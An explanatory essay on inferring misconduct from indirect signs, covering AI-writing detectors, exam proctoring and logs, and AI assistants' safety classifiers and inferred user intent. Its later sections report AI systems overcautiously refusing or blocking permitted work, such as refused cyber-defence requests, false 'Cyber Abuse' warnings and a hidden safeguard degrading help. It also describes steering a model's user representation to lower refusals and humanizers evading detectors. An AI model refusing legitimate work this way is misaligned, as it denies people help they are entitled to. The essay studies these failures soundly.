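# Inferring user misconduct from behaviour, and the harms of getting it wrong

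## What it means to infer misconduct from behaviour

Inferring misconduct from behaviour means concluding from indirect signs that a person has cheated, attacked a computer system or otherwise broken a rule, when nobody saw the act. Schools and universities do this with detectors, programs that score a student's writing, typing or exam conduct for signs of cheating. Companies that run AI assistants (models that answer requests or carry out tasks) now do something similar, often with a safety classifier, a separate model that assesses whether a request, an answer or a whole conversation falls in a restricted category such as cyber attack. Either system can raise a flag, but a flag indicates only possible misconduct. Depending on how a teacher or company responds to it, an innocent person can lose a grade, or access to a tool they work with.

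In September 2025 a teacher sent Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old at a Maryland high school, a screenshot from an AI-text detector. The detector gave a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on an assignment about the music she listens to. She replied that the work was hers and asked the teacher to try a different detector. The teacher did not answer, and docked her grade. Her mother met the teacher in November and told NPR (*Teachers are using software to see if students used AI*, 2025) that the teacher had never seen the reply and, after the meeting, no longer believed that Ostovitz had used AI.

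In the OpenAI forum post *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a programmer with the username sergeykomlev describes using Codex, the company's coding assistant, to write a tool for exporting account records from his own platform so they could be moved between internal systems. He says he received an automated warning for "Cyber Abuse" about a day later. He appealed and explained the project, but OpenAI let the warning stand without telling him which request had caused it or which rule it had applied. Only his side of the story is public. SC Media reported that users of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also saw its safeguards block standard software work as high-risk.

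### Text, act and person

When a text is flagged, people often draw three conclusions at once. They conclude that the essay or request has certain features, that the person who submitted it did something wrong or means to, and that this person deserves less trust from now on.

The export tool shows the difference between these conclusions. Suppose that it did trigger the warning, which sergeykomlev could only guess. Anyone who reads the request can confirm that code that gathers many users' account records and writes them to a file resembles a step in data theft. But the same code can move a firm's customers to its new system or steal records from somebody else's. Determining whether the programmer was stealing data requires facts from outside the request, such as who owns the servers, who authorised the export and where the file went. He says that the infrastructure, the users and the data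 were all his own, which the wording of a prompt can neither confirm nor refute.

Concluding that a user is a future risk takes still more evidence. Even a user proven to have stolen something might not steal again. A run of unproven flags is weaker evidence than it looks, because flags on one account are seldom independent. A developer who works on account management all year may set off the same classifier every week for the same innocent reason, much as a student with a plain, repetitive style may set off the same detector with every essay.

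In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) breaks the inference of misconduct from an essay into smaller steps: a passage statistically resembles machine-made text, a machine produced it, this student used AI, and this student broke the rules. He argues that no step follows logically from the one before, and that each needs further evidence or assumptions. A detector can contribute to the early steps at most.

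It is easy to overlook the difference between using AI and breaking the rules. Zi Shi, an Ohio student whose first language is Mandarin, told NPR that a detector had flagged an assignment he wrote himself and then cleaned up with Grammarly, a tool that corrects grammar with AI. His teacher suggested that Grammarly might have set the detector off. If so, the detector had found a real trace of AI, but the school still had to decide whether its rules allowed a grammar tool. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* makes the same distinction in legal terms, between what a student did and whether it was an offence.

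Judging the act is harder for AI assistants because the act may lie in the future. A student suspected of using AI on an essay either did or did not, but someone who asks an assistant how a network attack works may not have decided what to do.

Companies make all three judgements, and sometimes take care to keep them separate. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave, gives the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife. Claude should tell him. If he asks how to whittle a knife so that he can kill his sister, Claude should refuse, and it may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if he claims to have been joking. In this case, the evidence of intent comes from the user's own words. For the most dangerous tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to decline even if only one in a million of the people asking could use the answer to cause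 harm. That kind of refusal is based only on the text of the request, so it doesn't accuse the user of anything, though it still denies an honest researcher the answer.

OpenAI has moved some of its training in the same direction. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares two prompts that ask for the same technical details of igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to comply or refuse according to apparent intent, answered the drier wording in full and refused the blunter one. The paper's alternative, used in GPT-5, scores the answer instead of classifying the user. The model's training reward is the answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so a fully unsafe answer earns nothing however useful it is. The model must still judge what the user intends to do, and should refuse a user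 who announces a wish to blow up a building even high-level information that the policy would otherwise allow.

There is some reason to distrust judgements of intent that rest on wording. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 tasks, each written in a benign version, a malicious version and a dual-use version that could serve either purpose. Each dual-use version also has four paraphrases. In tests on a range of language models, slightly rewording a dual-use request often changed a model's answer from safe to unsafe or back, even though the meaning stayed the same. The models were therefore reacting to the phrasing and not to any purpose behind it.

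### From signal to appeal

Between the trace and its consequence for the person lies a chain of six steps:

1. **Signal:** what the system observes, such as the words of an essay, a record of keystrokes or a request for code.
2. **Inference:** the score or label that the system derives from the signal.
3. **Threshold:** the score above which the system, or the person using it, treats the case as suspect.
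4. **Action:** what happens to the person, from a conversation to a zero, a refusal or a closed account.
5. **Review:** a second look at the evidence, by a human or by another system.
6. **Appeal:** the person's own challenge to the result.

Review can come before or after action, and the order matters a good deal. John Grady, who teaches literature near Cleveland, runs all his students' essays through GPTZero's detector. If the estimated likelihood of AI use is above 50%, he checks the revision history to see how long the student spent and how many edits they made. If he finds few edits and very little time, he asks the student to talk about it. Students who admit to using AI rewrite the essay for less credit. Grady reviews before he acts, and each stage gives him a new kind of evidence. Schnell gives a mathematical reason to value the conversation. A detector has only the finished text,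 while a questioner can choose each question based on the last answer, and that freedom can never make the best available test less informative.

Ostovitz's teacher acted first, and the review came two months later because a parent asked for it. OpenAI also acts before review in some cases. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose suspicious activity exceeds a threshold can lose access to a model while the review runs. A company that fears an attack in progress has a better reason to act first than a teacher grading essays, but an innocent customer still loses access.

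Thresholds are also less comparable than they look. Grady starts to ask questions at 50%, and Ostovitz lost marks at about 31%. But a GPTZero percentage is the likelihood that a text is AI-generated, while a percentage from Turnitin, a much larger supplier of detection software to schools, is the share of the text that the software attributes to AI. A school that used the same 30% cut-off with both products would be applying two different rules.

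### Two kinds of error

A detector can flag an innocent person, which is a false positive, or pass over a guilty one, which is a miss. Four measures describe how often each happens, and people often confuse these measures. They are easier to understand as counts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a college runs 200 essays through a detector and someone knows the truth about each essay.

| | Misconduct | No misconduct | All essays |
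|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 152 | 162 |
| All essays | 40 | 160 | 200 |

- The **false positive rate** is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags: 8 of 160.
- The **detection rate** is the share of guilty cases that it flags: 30 of 40. Statisticians also call this sensitivity, power or the true positive rate.
- The **base rate** is the share of all cases in which misconduct really occurred, before any test: 40 of 200.
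- The **positive predictive value** is the share of flagged cases that are really guilty: 30 of 38.

The false positive rate and the positive predictive value both count the eight innocent students who were flagged, but against different totals. The false positive rate that a vendor advertises is based on the column of 160 innocent essays. A teacher looking at a flagged essay needs the positive predictive value, which is based on the row of 38 flagged essays. Lowering the threshold flags more essays, both guilty and innocent, but doesn't change the base rate, which is the proportion of students who cheated.

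In practice the college doesn't have the two inner columns. It sees 38 flagged essays and 162 unflagged ones, and has to find out the rest. Researchers avoid this problem by testing detectors on essays whose origin they know, but they must first decide what counts as misconduct. If they label every grammar-corrected essay as AI-written and the college permits grammar tools, the published error rates don't measure how often the detector is wrong by the college's rules.

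For assistants the columns are harder to fill in, because real users with bad intentions have good reason not to state them. Uppaal and colleagues could fill them in because they wrote the intent into the prompts, and four human annotators then agreed almost every time on which prompts were malicious.

### What schools have in common with assistants

Schools are useful here mainly because they have left a record. Turnitin sold plagiarism detection long before it added AI detection in 2023. In a nationally representative poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, more than 40% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used AI detectors in the previous school year. Schools also tend to have written rules on what students may do and procedures for deciding whether they did it, so disputes leave documents. One student's lawsuit against Adelphi University, for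 example, followed a misconduct hearing and an internal appeal, according to the law firm Steptoe. No comparable documents exist for sergeykomlev's warning. Cases that reach a court are hardly a fair sample of all accusations, but they show how an institution reasoned.

The two settings are fairly similar. Both kinds of system rely on traces that innocent and guilty people can both leave. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, another Codex user, horiyuko157, complained of a warning after building a web page editor. A forum reply suggested, as one possible explanation, that some ordinary development work resembles patterns of cyber misuse. Suppliers in both settings also say that a flag does not establish misconduct. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* quotes Turnitin's position that a finding of misconduct takes human judgement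 and the school's own policy. OpenAI tells users that a safety notice does not by itself mean they broke its rules.

In both settings, innocent people change how they work to look less guilty. Ostovitz now runs her homework through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment. sergeykomlev wanted to know how to phrase his requests.

### Where the comparison may fail

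Four differences could break the comparison, and each needs testing against evidence.

**How common the misconduct is.** Many students have a deadline and access to an AI model, so cheating with one may be common. Serious attackers probably make up a far smaller share of the people who ask an assistant about security or chemistry, though no public count confirms this. Anthropic's thought experiment imagines 1,000 people asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, and supposes that most of them are curious or want to stay safe.

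The harm of missing a case varies. A student who cheats undetected receives a mark they did not earn. Turnitin told NPR that avoiding false accusations matters more than catching all AI writing. Anthropic's one-in-a-million rule reverses that priority for the worst cases. This is reasonable if the harm is mass death, but it is a poor argument for strictness about export tools.

Cases also differ in whether the person learns of the suspicion. Ostovitz at least saw the screenshot. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards could, without telling the user, make the model less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. The programmer Simon Willison criticised this policy on his weblog. Anthropic soon made the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off. Hidden measures also distort the evidence about errors,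 because people who do not know that a classifier flagged them cannot complain, and their cases are never counted.

People accused of misconduct do not always get a useful chance to defend themselves. Ostovitz's grade came back into question when her mother met with the teacher. sergeykomlev could fill in a form but was given no charge specific enough to answer. An assistant could in principle do better than either process, because it is already talking to the user and can ask what the code is for. But Anthropic concedes that Claude usually cannot verify what users say about themselves. A teacher can ask a student to defend an essay's argument on the spot, while a thief asked whether he owns a database would give Claude the same answer as the owner.

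## How academic detectors read essays, typing and exam conduct

Schools look for cheating in finished essays and in records from exam software and learning platforms, such as page requests, webcam video and keystrokes.

### Scoring predictability

A language model generates text by giving a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be parts of words.) A detector can run the same calculation on an existing essay. It goes through the text in order and records the probability that the model gives to each word the student actually used. *Perplexity* combines these probabilities into one number. If the model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

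perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose an essay contains the sentence "After the storm, the power went out again." After reading the first four words, the model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 (invented numbers) to "power", "went", "out" and "again" in turn. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. That is roughly the uncertainty of guessing among three equally likely words each time. If the student had written "the power sulked until Thursday", the probabilities might be 1/2, 1/10,000, 1/20 and 1/50, and the perplexity would be about 67.

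Text from a language model tends to have low perplexity because the model mostly produces probable words. Some detectors also measure *burstiness*, which is how much perplexity varies across a text. According to the research group Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on both.

Plenty of people write predictable prose, though. Schnell points to technical fields with standard wording and to writers working in a second language. In those cases the detector correctly measures the text as predictable, but not because a machine wrote it. In the extreme case, a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers carries no information about its author because it is the same whoever writes it.

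### Learning from examples

Other detectors are classifiers, models trained on labelled examples to distinguish human writing from AI writing. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes how the company built one. OpenAI collected texts that it believed people had written, divided each into a prompt and a response, and had various language models respond to the same prompts. It then trained a classifier on the pairs of human and AI responses. Both texts in a pair dealt with the same topic, so the classifier could not distinguish them by subject matter alone.

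Pangram and Originality.ai, two commercial detectors, also use trained classifiers. Pangram finds human texts that its classifier gets wrong and trains it further on them, a step called hard-negative mining. A classifier can pick up patterns that perplexity misses, but its accuracy depends on its training examples. OpenAI warned that its classifier was sometimes extremely confident in a wrong answer on text very different from its training data.

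There is also a limit that no method can beat. Schnell imagines an ideal detector that knows exactly how likely every possible essay is to come from a human and from an AI, with the two sources equally common. Its best strategy is to name the likelier source each time, and it errs whenever the less likely source produced the essay. Adding up those errors over all possible essays gives

smallest possible error = ½ × (1 − TV)

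where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce exactly the same distribution of texts and 1 if no text could come from both. If the distributions overlap by 10%, TV is 0.9 and even the ideal detector is wrong 5% of the time. Nobody can calculate the true overlap, because there is no single distribution of human writing. A schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write very differently, and AI models differ too. Longer texts can help by supplying more evidence, and OpenAI called its own classifier very unreliable below 1,000 characters.

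### What "mixed" means

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) explains GPTZero's labels. The software estimates the probability that a document is "human", "AI" or "mixed", then reports the most probable label with low, medium or high confidence. "Human" means people wrote all of it. "AI" means AI produced most of it, which includes a person's own text that an AI has rewritten. "Mixed" means it contains both human and AI writing.

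A "mixed" label is therefore a claim about how somebody produced the text. GPTZero reports uncertainty through its confidence rating, so "mixed" does not mean that the software could not decide. A teacher would also be wrong to treat "mixed" as a milder form of "AI", since the rules may allow some AI help.

### The record in 2023

OpenAI released its classifier for AI-written text in January 2023. On a set of difficult English texts, it flagged 26% of those written by AI and 9% of those written by humans. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

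*Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff et al., 2023) evaluated 14 detectors on 54 documents of known origin. Nine people each supplied six documents: one they wrote in English, one they wrote in another language and machine-translated, two written by ChatGPT, one written by ChatGPT that they edited by hand, and one written by ChatGPT that they paraphrased with Quillbot. Turnitin was the most accurate detector, classifying 76% of the documents correctly.

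Accuracy varied widely between types of document, which the overall scores don't show. If uncertain results count as wrong, the detectors on average correctly identified 94% of the human texts written in English but only 15% of the paraphrased AI texts. Most were biased towards classifying texts as human-written.

GPTZero was the exception, flagging nine of the 18 texts that people had written. Six of those nine had been machine-translated, which may leave traces of AI in a text even when its ideas and original wording are entirely human. GPTZero also flagged 33 of the 36 AI-written documents, so nine of its 42 flags were false, rather than the half given at one point in the paper.

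Eight detectors, including Turnitin, flagged none of the 18 human texts, but such a small sample is weak evidence that they rarely flag human writing. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% of human writing would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18. The results were also not fully repeatable. The team accidentally submitted one document twice to Check For AI, which reported a low risk of AI writing the first time and a high risk five days later.

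Turnitin's claims about its AI detector changed within weeks of the launch that spring. Annie Chechitelli, its chief product officer, initially put the false positive rate at less than 1%. EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool* quotes her saying that the software flagged writing only at 98% confidence. Seven weeks after the launch, Turnitin (2023) reported that results in real use differed from those in its laboratory. It ran 800,000 pieces of academic writing from before ChatGPT through the detector and found that false positives were more common when the software attributed less than 20% of a document to AI. They were also more common in the first and last few sentences of a document.

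The company put an asterisk on scores below 20% and raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300. It now claimed a false positive rate below 1% only for documents that scored above 20%, and gave no figure for the rest. It had considered hiding the low scores, but teachers objected to losing the information.

Turnitin also published a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%. Chechitelli, in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, defines it as the likelihood that a person wrote a sentence that the software has highlighted. Despite its name, the figure is therefore a share of the highlighted sentences, equal to 100% minus the positive predictive value. More than half of the wrongly highlighted sentences were right next to real AI writing, so the software had often found AI text in the document but misjudged where it began or ended.

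### Current detectors

The best commercial detectors have improved much since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and on matching passages from four language models. At a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai about 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. They differed more in how often they missed AI text. Of the passages by Claude Opus 4, Pangram missed 2%, GPTZero 3% and Originality.ai 37%.

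An open-source detector in the same test, trained on output from the much older GPT-2, flagged 95% of the human passages at that threshold. Error rates vary too much between AI detectors for a single figure to be meaningful, so a school that chooses a free tool cannot rely on the accuracy figures of a commercial one.

Jabarian and Imas used news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, but no student essays. Isley and colleagues came closer to schoolwork by examining 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays. OpenAI released ChatGPT one day before the 2022 deadline, so the researchers treated any flag on an essay from 2020 to 2022 as false. The table gives the lowest and highest annual figures for those three years.

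| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed" with any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence results raises GPTZero's false-flag rate on essays from almost zero to more than 1%. The effect is larger per applicant because each essay is another chance for an error. Under the looser rule for Pangram, nearly 12% of the 2022 applicants would have had at least one essay flagged. Students submit many assignments over a school year, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide to their risk of being falsely flagged.

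Leftover material in a file can also change the result. When Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay prompts and formatting marks before their analysis, the labels of 1,015 essays changed, 865 of them from "AI" to something else. A teacher who pastes in an essay with the assignment question at the top may get a different result from one who pastes in only the student's words.

By 2025, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero labelled "AI" with high confidence, although the programme forbade AI use. The detector had a low error rate on old essays, so it is hard to attribute so large a rise to false flags. But nobody knows whether AI wrote a given essay from those years.

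Experienced readers were not a reliable alternative. Five admissions officers each judged up to 100 of the essays. Given one essay that GPTZero had labelled AI-written and one it had labelled human-written, they would have rated the first as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure therefore measures their agreement with GPTZero.

Epoch AI tested the versions of three AI detectors available in June 2026 on 495 passages from 99 published authors, all written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. All three caught nearly every AI passage written from a simple prompt. When a model was given five samples of an author's work and told to imitate the style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of those passages, and at least 24% in scientific writing.

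Evidence on deliberately disguised AI text is less consistent. Jabarian and Imas tested text rewritten by StealthGPT, a "humanizer" designed to evade detection. Pangram still caught most of it, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used another humanizer, Undetectable AI, and neither detector then caught more than about 4% of the AI-written texts. A detector's ability to catch text altered by one humanizer evidently does not carry over to text altered by another.

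Karr and colleagues also ran both detectors on 642 abstracts of published research from four fields. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Some of these researchers may well have used AI, so the recent figures are not false positive rates. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of those in theology.

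The study found that long words and academic vocabulary were associated with higher scores. The same detectors flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, so theologians' traditional style does not seem to explain the results by itself. Theologians may have used AI more than chemists, or their style may have changed, and a score is not enough to tell which.

All these results concern purpose-built detectors. Some people instead ask a chatbot whether a text is AI-written, which works badly. Karr and colleagues included a general language model, GPT-5 Nano, for comparison, and it flagged 46.7% of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 as AI-written. The lawyer Antony Haynes told ABA Journal that when he gave ChatGPT seven excerpts from his own pre-pandemic writing, it put the chance of AI authorship at 30% or more for every one.

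### Platform logs

Records of conduct can look like firmer evidence than writing style because they concern what a student did at a particular time. In March 2021, Dartmouth College's medical school used such records to charge 17 students with cheating on remote closed-book exams. The records came from Canvas, the platform that held the students' course materials and logged activity on their accounts. According to the digital-rights group EFF, a single confirmed case of misconduct led the school to search a whole year of these logs.

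A log entry of this kind shows that a device signed in to the student's account contacted the platform, but not that the student was looking at the page. A laptop or phone with a course page open can keep contacting the server while its owner does something else. At least two students argued that administrators had mistaken such automatic activity for cheating, and the school soon dropped seven cases. The newsletter On EdTech reproduces an email about one of those cases, in which the school conceded that automated processes had probably created the data.

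The other ten students waited until June, some of them facing expulsion or suspension. *Dartmouth medical school drops online cheating cases against students* (2021) reports that the dean, Duane Compton, then dismissed all remaining charges and apologised. In an email quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio, he cited new information from the company that supplied the platform. The school had charged the students before it understood its main evidence, though it could have asked the company at the start. The dismissals do not prove that all 17 students were innocent.

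### Webcams and gaze

Exam-monitoring software records a candidate's video and sound and flags events that might indicate cheating. California used it in October 2020, when it first held its bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, online. The State Bar of California counted 8,920 people who took the exam online. ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* reported that 3,190 of them, nearly 36%, had their videos flagged. The flagged behaviour included having food or a phone and looking off-screen, according to Bloomberg Law's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* (2020).

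Staff then watched the flagged videos, and the bar sent 432 notices of a suspected violation. By January 8, ABA Journal reported, it had upheld 47 of them, with six still pending. That is about 1.5% of the people the software had flagged. The bar required clear and convincing evidence, so some of the others may have broken a rule without leaving enough proof. Still, more than 2,700 flags led to no notice.

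Lawyers for the candidates said the notices cited eyes intermittently out of the camera's view, audio that did not work and people absent from their computers. Candidates look away to think or because they hear a noise. A badly placed webcam can miss their eyes when they lean forward, and a microphone can fail without anyone touching it. Leaving the desk may well break the rules, but a candidate who does so has not necessarily gone to look up an answer.

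The California figures also don't show how many candidates cheated without setting off the software, because the review began with flagged videos. Someone who kept notes beside the screen, or on it, might never have looked away for long.

### Keystrokes and draft histories

A keystroke tool records when a student presses each key, deletes a passage or pastes one in. A draft history stores successive versions of the document. Both rely on the idea that someone composing an essay pauses, goes back and changes things, while a copied essay may be pasted in as one block or typed straight through.

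A large paste has many innocent explanations. The student may have written the essay in another program, dictated it, or moved paragraphs from an earlier file. A short editing time could mean that the student worked from a full handwritten draft. Conversely, a student can type out an AI-written essay, adding pauses and corrections. Schnell notes that draft histories are imperfect and that people can manipulate some evidence of the writing process.

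A good record is therefore stronger evidence of innocence than a missing one is of guilt. ABA Journal describes a law student accused of using AI on an appellate brief that had taken her eight weeks. She had extensive documentation and feedback her instructor had given while she wrote it, and the school dismissed the case. Faking such a record would take considerable effort. But an equally innocent student who wrote the same brief in a single file, without saving versions, would have much less evidence.

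### Permitted help

As with Zi Shi's use of Grammarly, finding AI in a text does not show whether the student broke a rule. Schnell describes one writer who uses AI only to correct grammar, another who takes an outline from it but writes every sentence, and another who supplies the argument, gets a draft from AI and then reworks every paragraph. Whoever prepares a detector's training data has to give such texts labels like "human" or "AI", and a school may draw the line somewhere else.

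Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and of recent ones. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%, although both had passed every original. They flagged 80% and 49% of the rewritten recent abstracts, respectively. The researchers conclude that people who honestly use AI to edit their writing run a greater risk of punishment than people who disguise AI writing with a humanizer.

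That conclusion depends on what counts as editing. The prompt asked the model to make the prose sound more human-like and to change at least something, which goes well beyond correcting grammar and which many teachers would forbid. The experiment still shows that the detectors respond to AI wording even when the ideas and the first draft came from a person.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools choose a cautious threshold so that light help from a tool such as Grammarly is unlikely to cause a flag, but they did not test texts with that kind of help. For heavier rewriting, the threshold made little difference in Karr and colleagues' experiment, where Pangram flagged 85% of the recent rewritten abstracts at a threshold of 0.4 and 80% at 0.6. "Mixed" labels look better suited to partial help, but they also produced the most false flags on the old admissions essays.

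An essay's text doesn't show whether the student was allowed to use AI. In Turnitin's early usage figures, 9.6% of 38.5 million submissions scored above 20% for AI writing, but the 38.5 million included assignments where teachers had allowed or required AI.

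## How AI assistants infer what a user intends

Both the language model that writes an AI assistant's answers and separate safety classifiers can judge the user. The model forms an internal picture of the person from the conversation, and this picture influences its replies. Many companies also run classifiers that can block an answer the model would otherwise give.

A refused user often cannot tell whether the model or a classifier was responsible. The difference matters to users who want to explain themselves. A model can take an explanation into account in its next reply, but Jordan (2026) notes in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that no later message can undo a classifier's block.

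Classifiers make nearly all refusals of computer security requests. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) recorded 5,614 refusals across seven closed models, whose weights are private. The provider's filters produced 5,586 of these, including cases where the provider switched to another model.

### The model's picture of its user

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched these activations for the model's representation of its user. The study covered three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B) and used about 27,000 real chatbot conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts.

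They first gave a model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including gender, income, trust in AI, and whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. They treated the probabilities the model gave to the options as its "belief" about the user, whether or not that belief was correct.

They then took the model's activations at the end of the conversation, *h*, and compressed them into a list of only 128 numbers, *v*. A second copy of the model received the questions without the conversation. The researchers added *v* to this copy's own activations, *h′*:

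v = A × h

new h′ = h′ + B × v

A and B are tables of numbers that the researchers adjusted until the copy's answers matched the original's as closely as possible. *v* was the copy's only source of information about the conversation, so it had to include whatever details about the user the copy needed to match those answers.

This gives a way to read and edit the model's picture of a user. To read it, the researchers trained a simple classifier on *v*, which recovered the model's inferences about the user almost as well as a classifier trained on the full activations. To edit it, they calculated the average *v* for users the model took to be adversarial and for users it took to be benign, then added the difference to the activations. Edits of this kind, tried on all 13 attributes, changed Llama's answer about the user in 78% of tests, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. They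 also changed its answers about the other attributes 37% of the time, so they were not very precise. The edits worked less well in Qwen (51%) and OLMo (44%).

The researchers then tested whether inferred intent affects refusals, using only Llama and a standard set of harmful requests. Llama normally refused 98% of them. When they shifted its representation of the user from adversarial towards benign, it refused 62% of the same requests. Part of this drop came from disturbing the model, since random edits and an edit to its representation of the user's gender each reduced refusals to 87%. That leaves about 25 percentage points that depend on inferred intent. Llama still refused most of the requests, so their content mattered as well.

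The experiment showed that Llama refuses fewer harmful requests from a user it takes to be benign. It did not test whether Llama refuses more harmless requests from a user it takes to be adversarial, which is the more important question for someone wrongly suspected.

In all three models, four attributes also lay along almost the same direction in *v*: adversarial intent, a hostile tone, distrust of AI, and low tolerance for its mistakes. (Their average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 means an identical direction.) The models may therefore represent an innocent user who is rude or sceptical much as they represent an attacker. The overlap could partly reflect the data, because more than half of the texts were adversarial prompts, which may differ from ordinary chats in all four attributes.

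### What is known about deployed models

Deployed assistants use much larger models with different safety training, and outsiders cannot edit the activations of closed ones. There is some evidence that these models also represent traits of the user. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers describe a tool they trained to translate the activations of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 into text. Its descriptions include user traits such as gender.

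Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, tested whether that picture changes how a deployed model treats people. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, gives the model the logged-in user's email address. The researchers supplied 280 identities and sent the same 100 or so borderline requests to Claude Sonnet 5 under each one.

On average, Sonnet refused well-known AI figures about as often as ordinary people. There was a larger difference in how often it expressed suspicion, by questioning the user's motive or asking for a justification before helping. It was suspicious of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, 7.3 percentage points less often than the average for ordinary people, and of the linguist Emily Bender 14 points more often. The researchers found no sign that anyone had designed or sought this treatment.

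The differences among ordinary people were small, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point after the researchers removed random noise. An ordinary user's name therefore seems to matter little. But these tests varied only a name, an email address and a job, and an assistant could learn far more about someone from a long conversation. Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of the trials examined, so a company that monitored only the written reasoning would usually miss the effect.

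### Requests from a cyber-defence contest

Intent is hard for any system to infer in security work, because defenders have to study the same weaknesses and tools that attackers use. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised the work, so the researchers treated every refusal as an error.

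| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation, such as "blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests for help with "blue team" work, the defenders' side of a security exercise. GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6%. The rate also depended on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them, 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, and none about analysing logs.

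The researchers describe the requests with and without attack vocabulary as equivalent in meaning, but they did not match them in pairs, so a student who writes "payload" may well be asking for something different from a student who doesn't. Judging by the overall percentages, only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any of the 11 attack words on the researchers' list, so these words cannot explain most of the refusals.

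In a further analysis, the researchers trained one program to predict refusals from a numerical summary of each request's whole meaning, and another to predict them from attack words and statements of authorisation alone. Given one refused and one answered request, the first program would correctly identify the refused one 83% of the time and the second only 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. This also suggests that the models reacted more to a general resemblance to harmful requests than to particular words.

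The reported refusal rates are probably too high. The researchers counted refusals with a program that searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm unable to" and "could be misused for". In a check on 200 answers, the program labelled 50% as refusals and human raters only 35%. The program would count an answer as a refusal even if it gave full instructions and only added that they could be misused. Such warnings are probably more common in answers about exploits than in answers about logs, so the error may also have exaggerated the gaps in the table.

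### Why a true justification can count against the user

Anyone can type that they have permission, so the statement's value as evidence depends on who tends to make it. This may explain why the students did worse when they said they had permission.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 defenders and 100 attackers ask an assistant similar questions about breaking into a server. Only 90 of the defenders mention that they have permission. Attackers expect suspicion, so 40 of them falsely claim to have permission.

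| | Claims permission | Does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 90 | 810 |
| Attackers | 40 | 60 |

Attackers make up 31% of the people who claim permission (40 of 130), but only 7% of the people who do not mention it (60 of 870). An assistant that had learned these proportions would have good reason to become warier on seeing the claim, even though most of the people making it are telling the truth. The general rule is

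odds of an attack after the claim = odds before × (share of attackers who make the claim ÷ share of defenders who make it)

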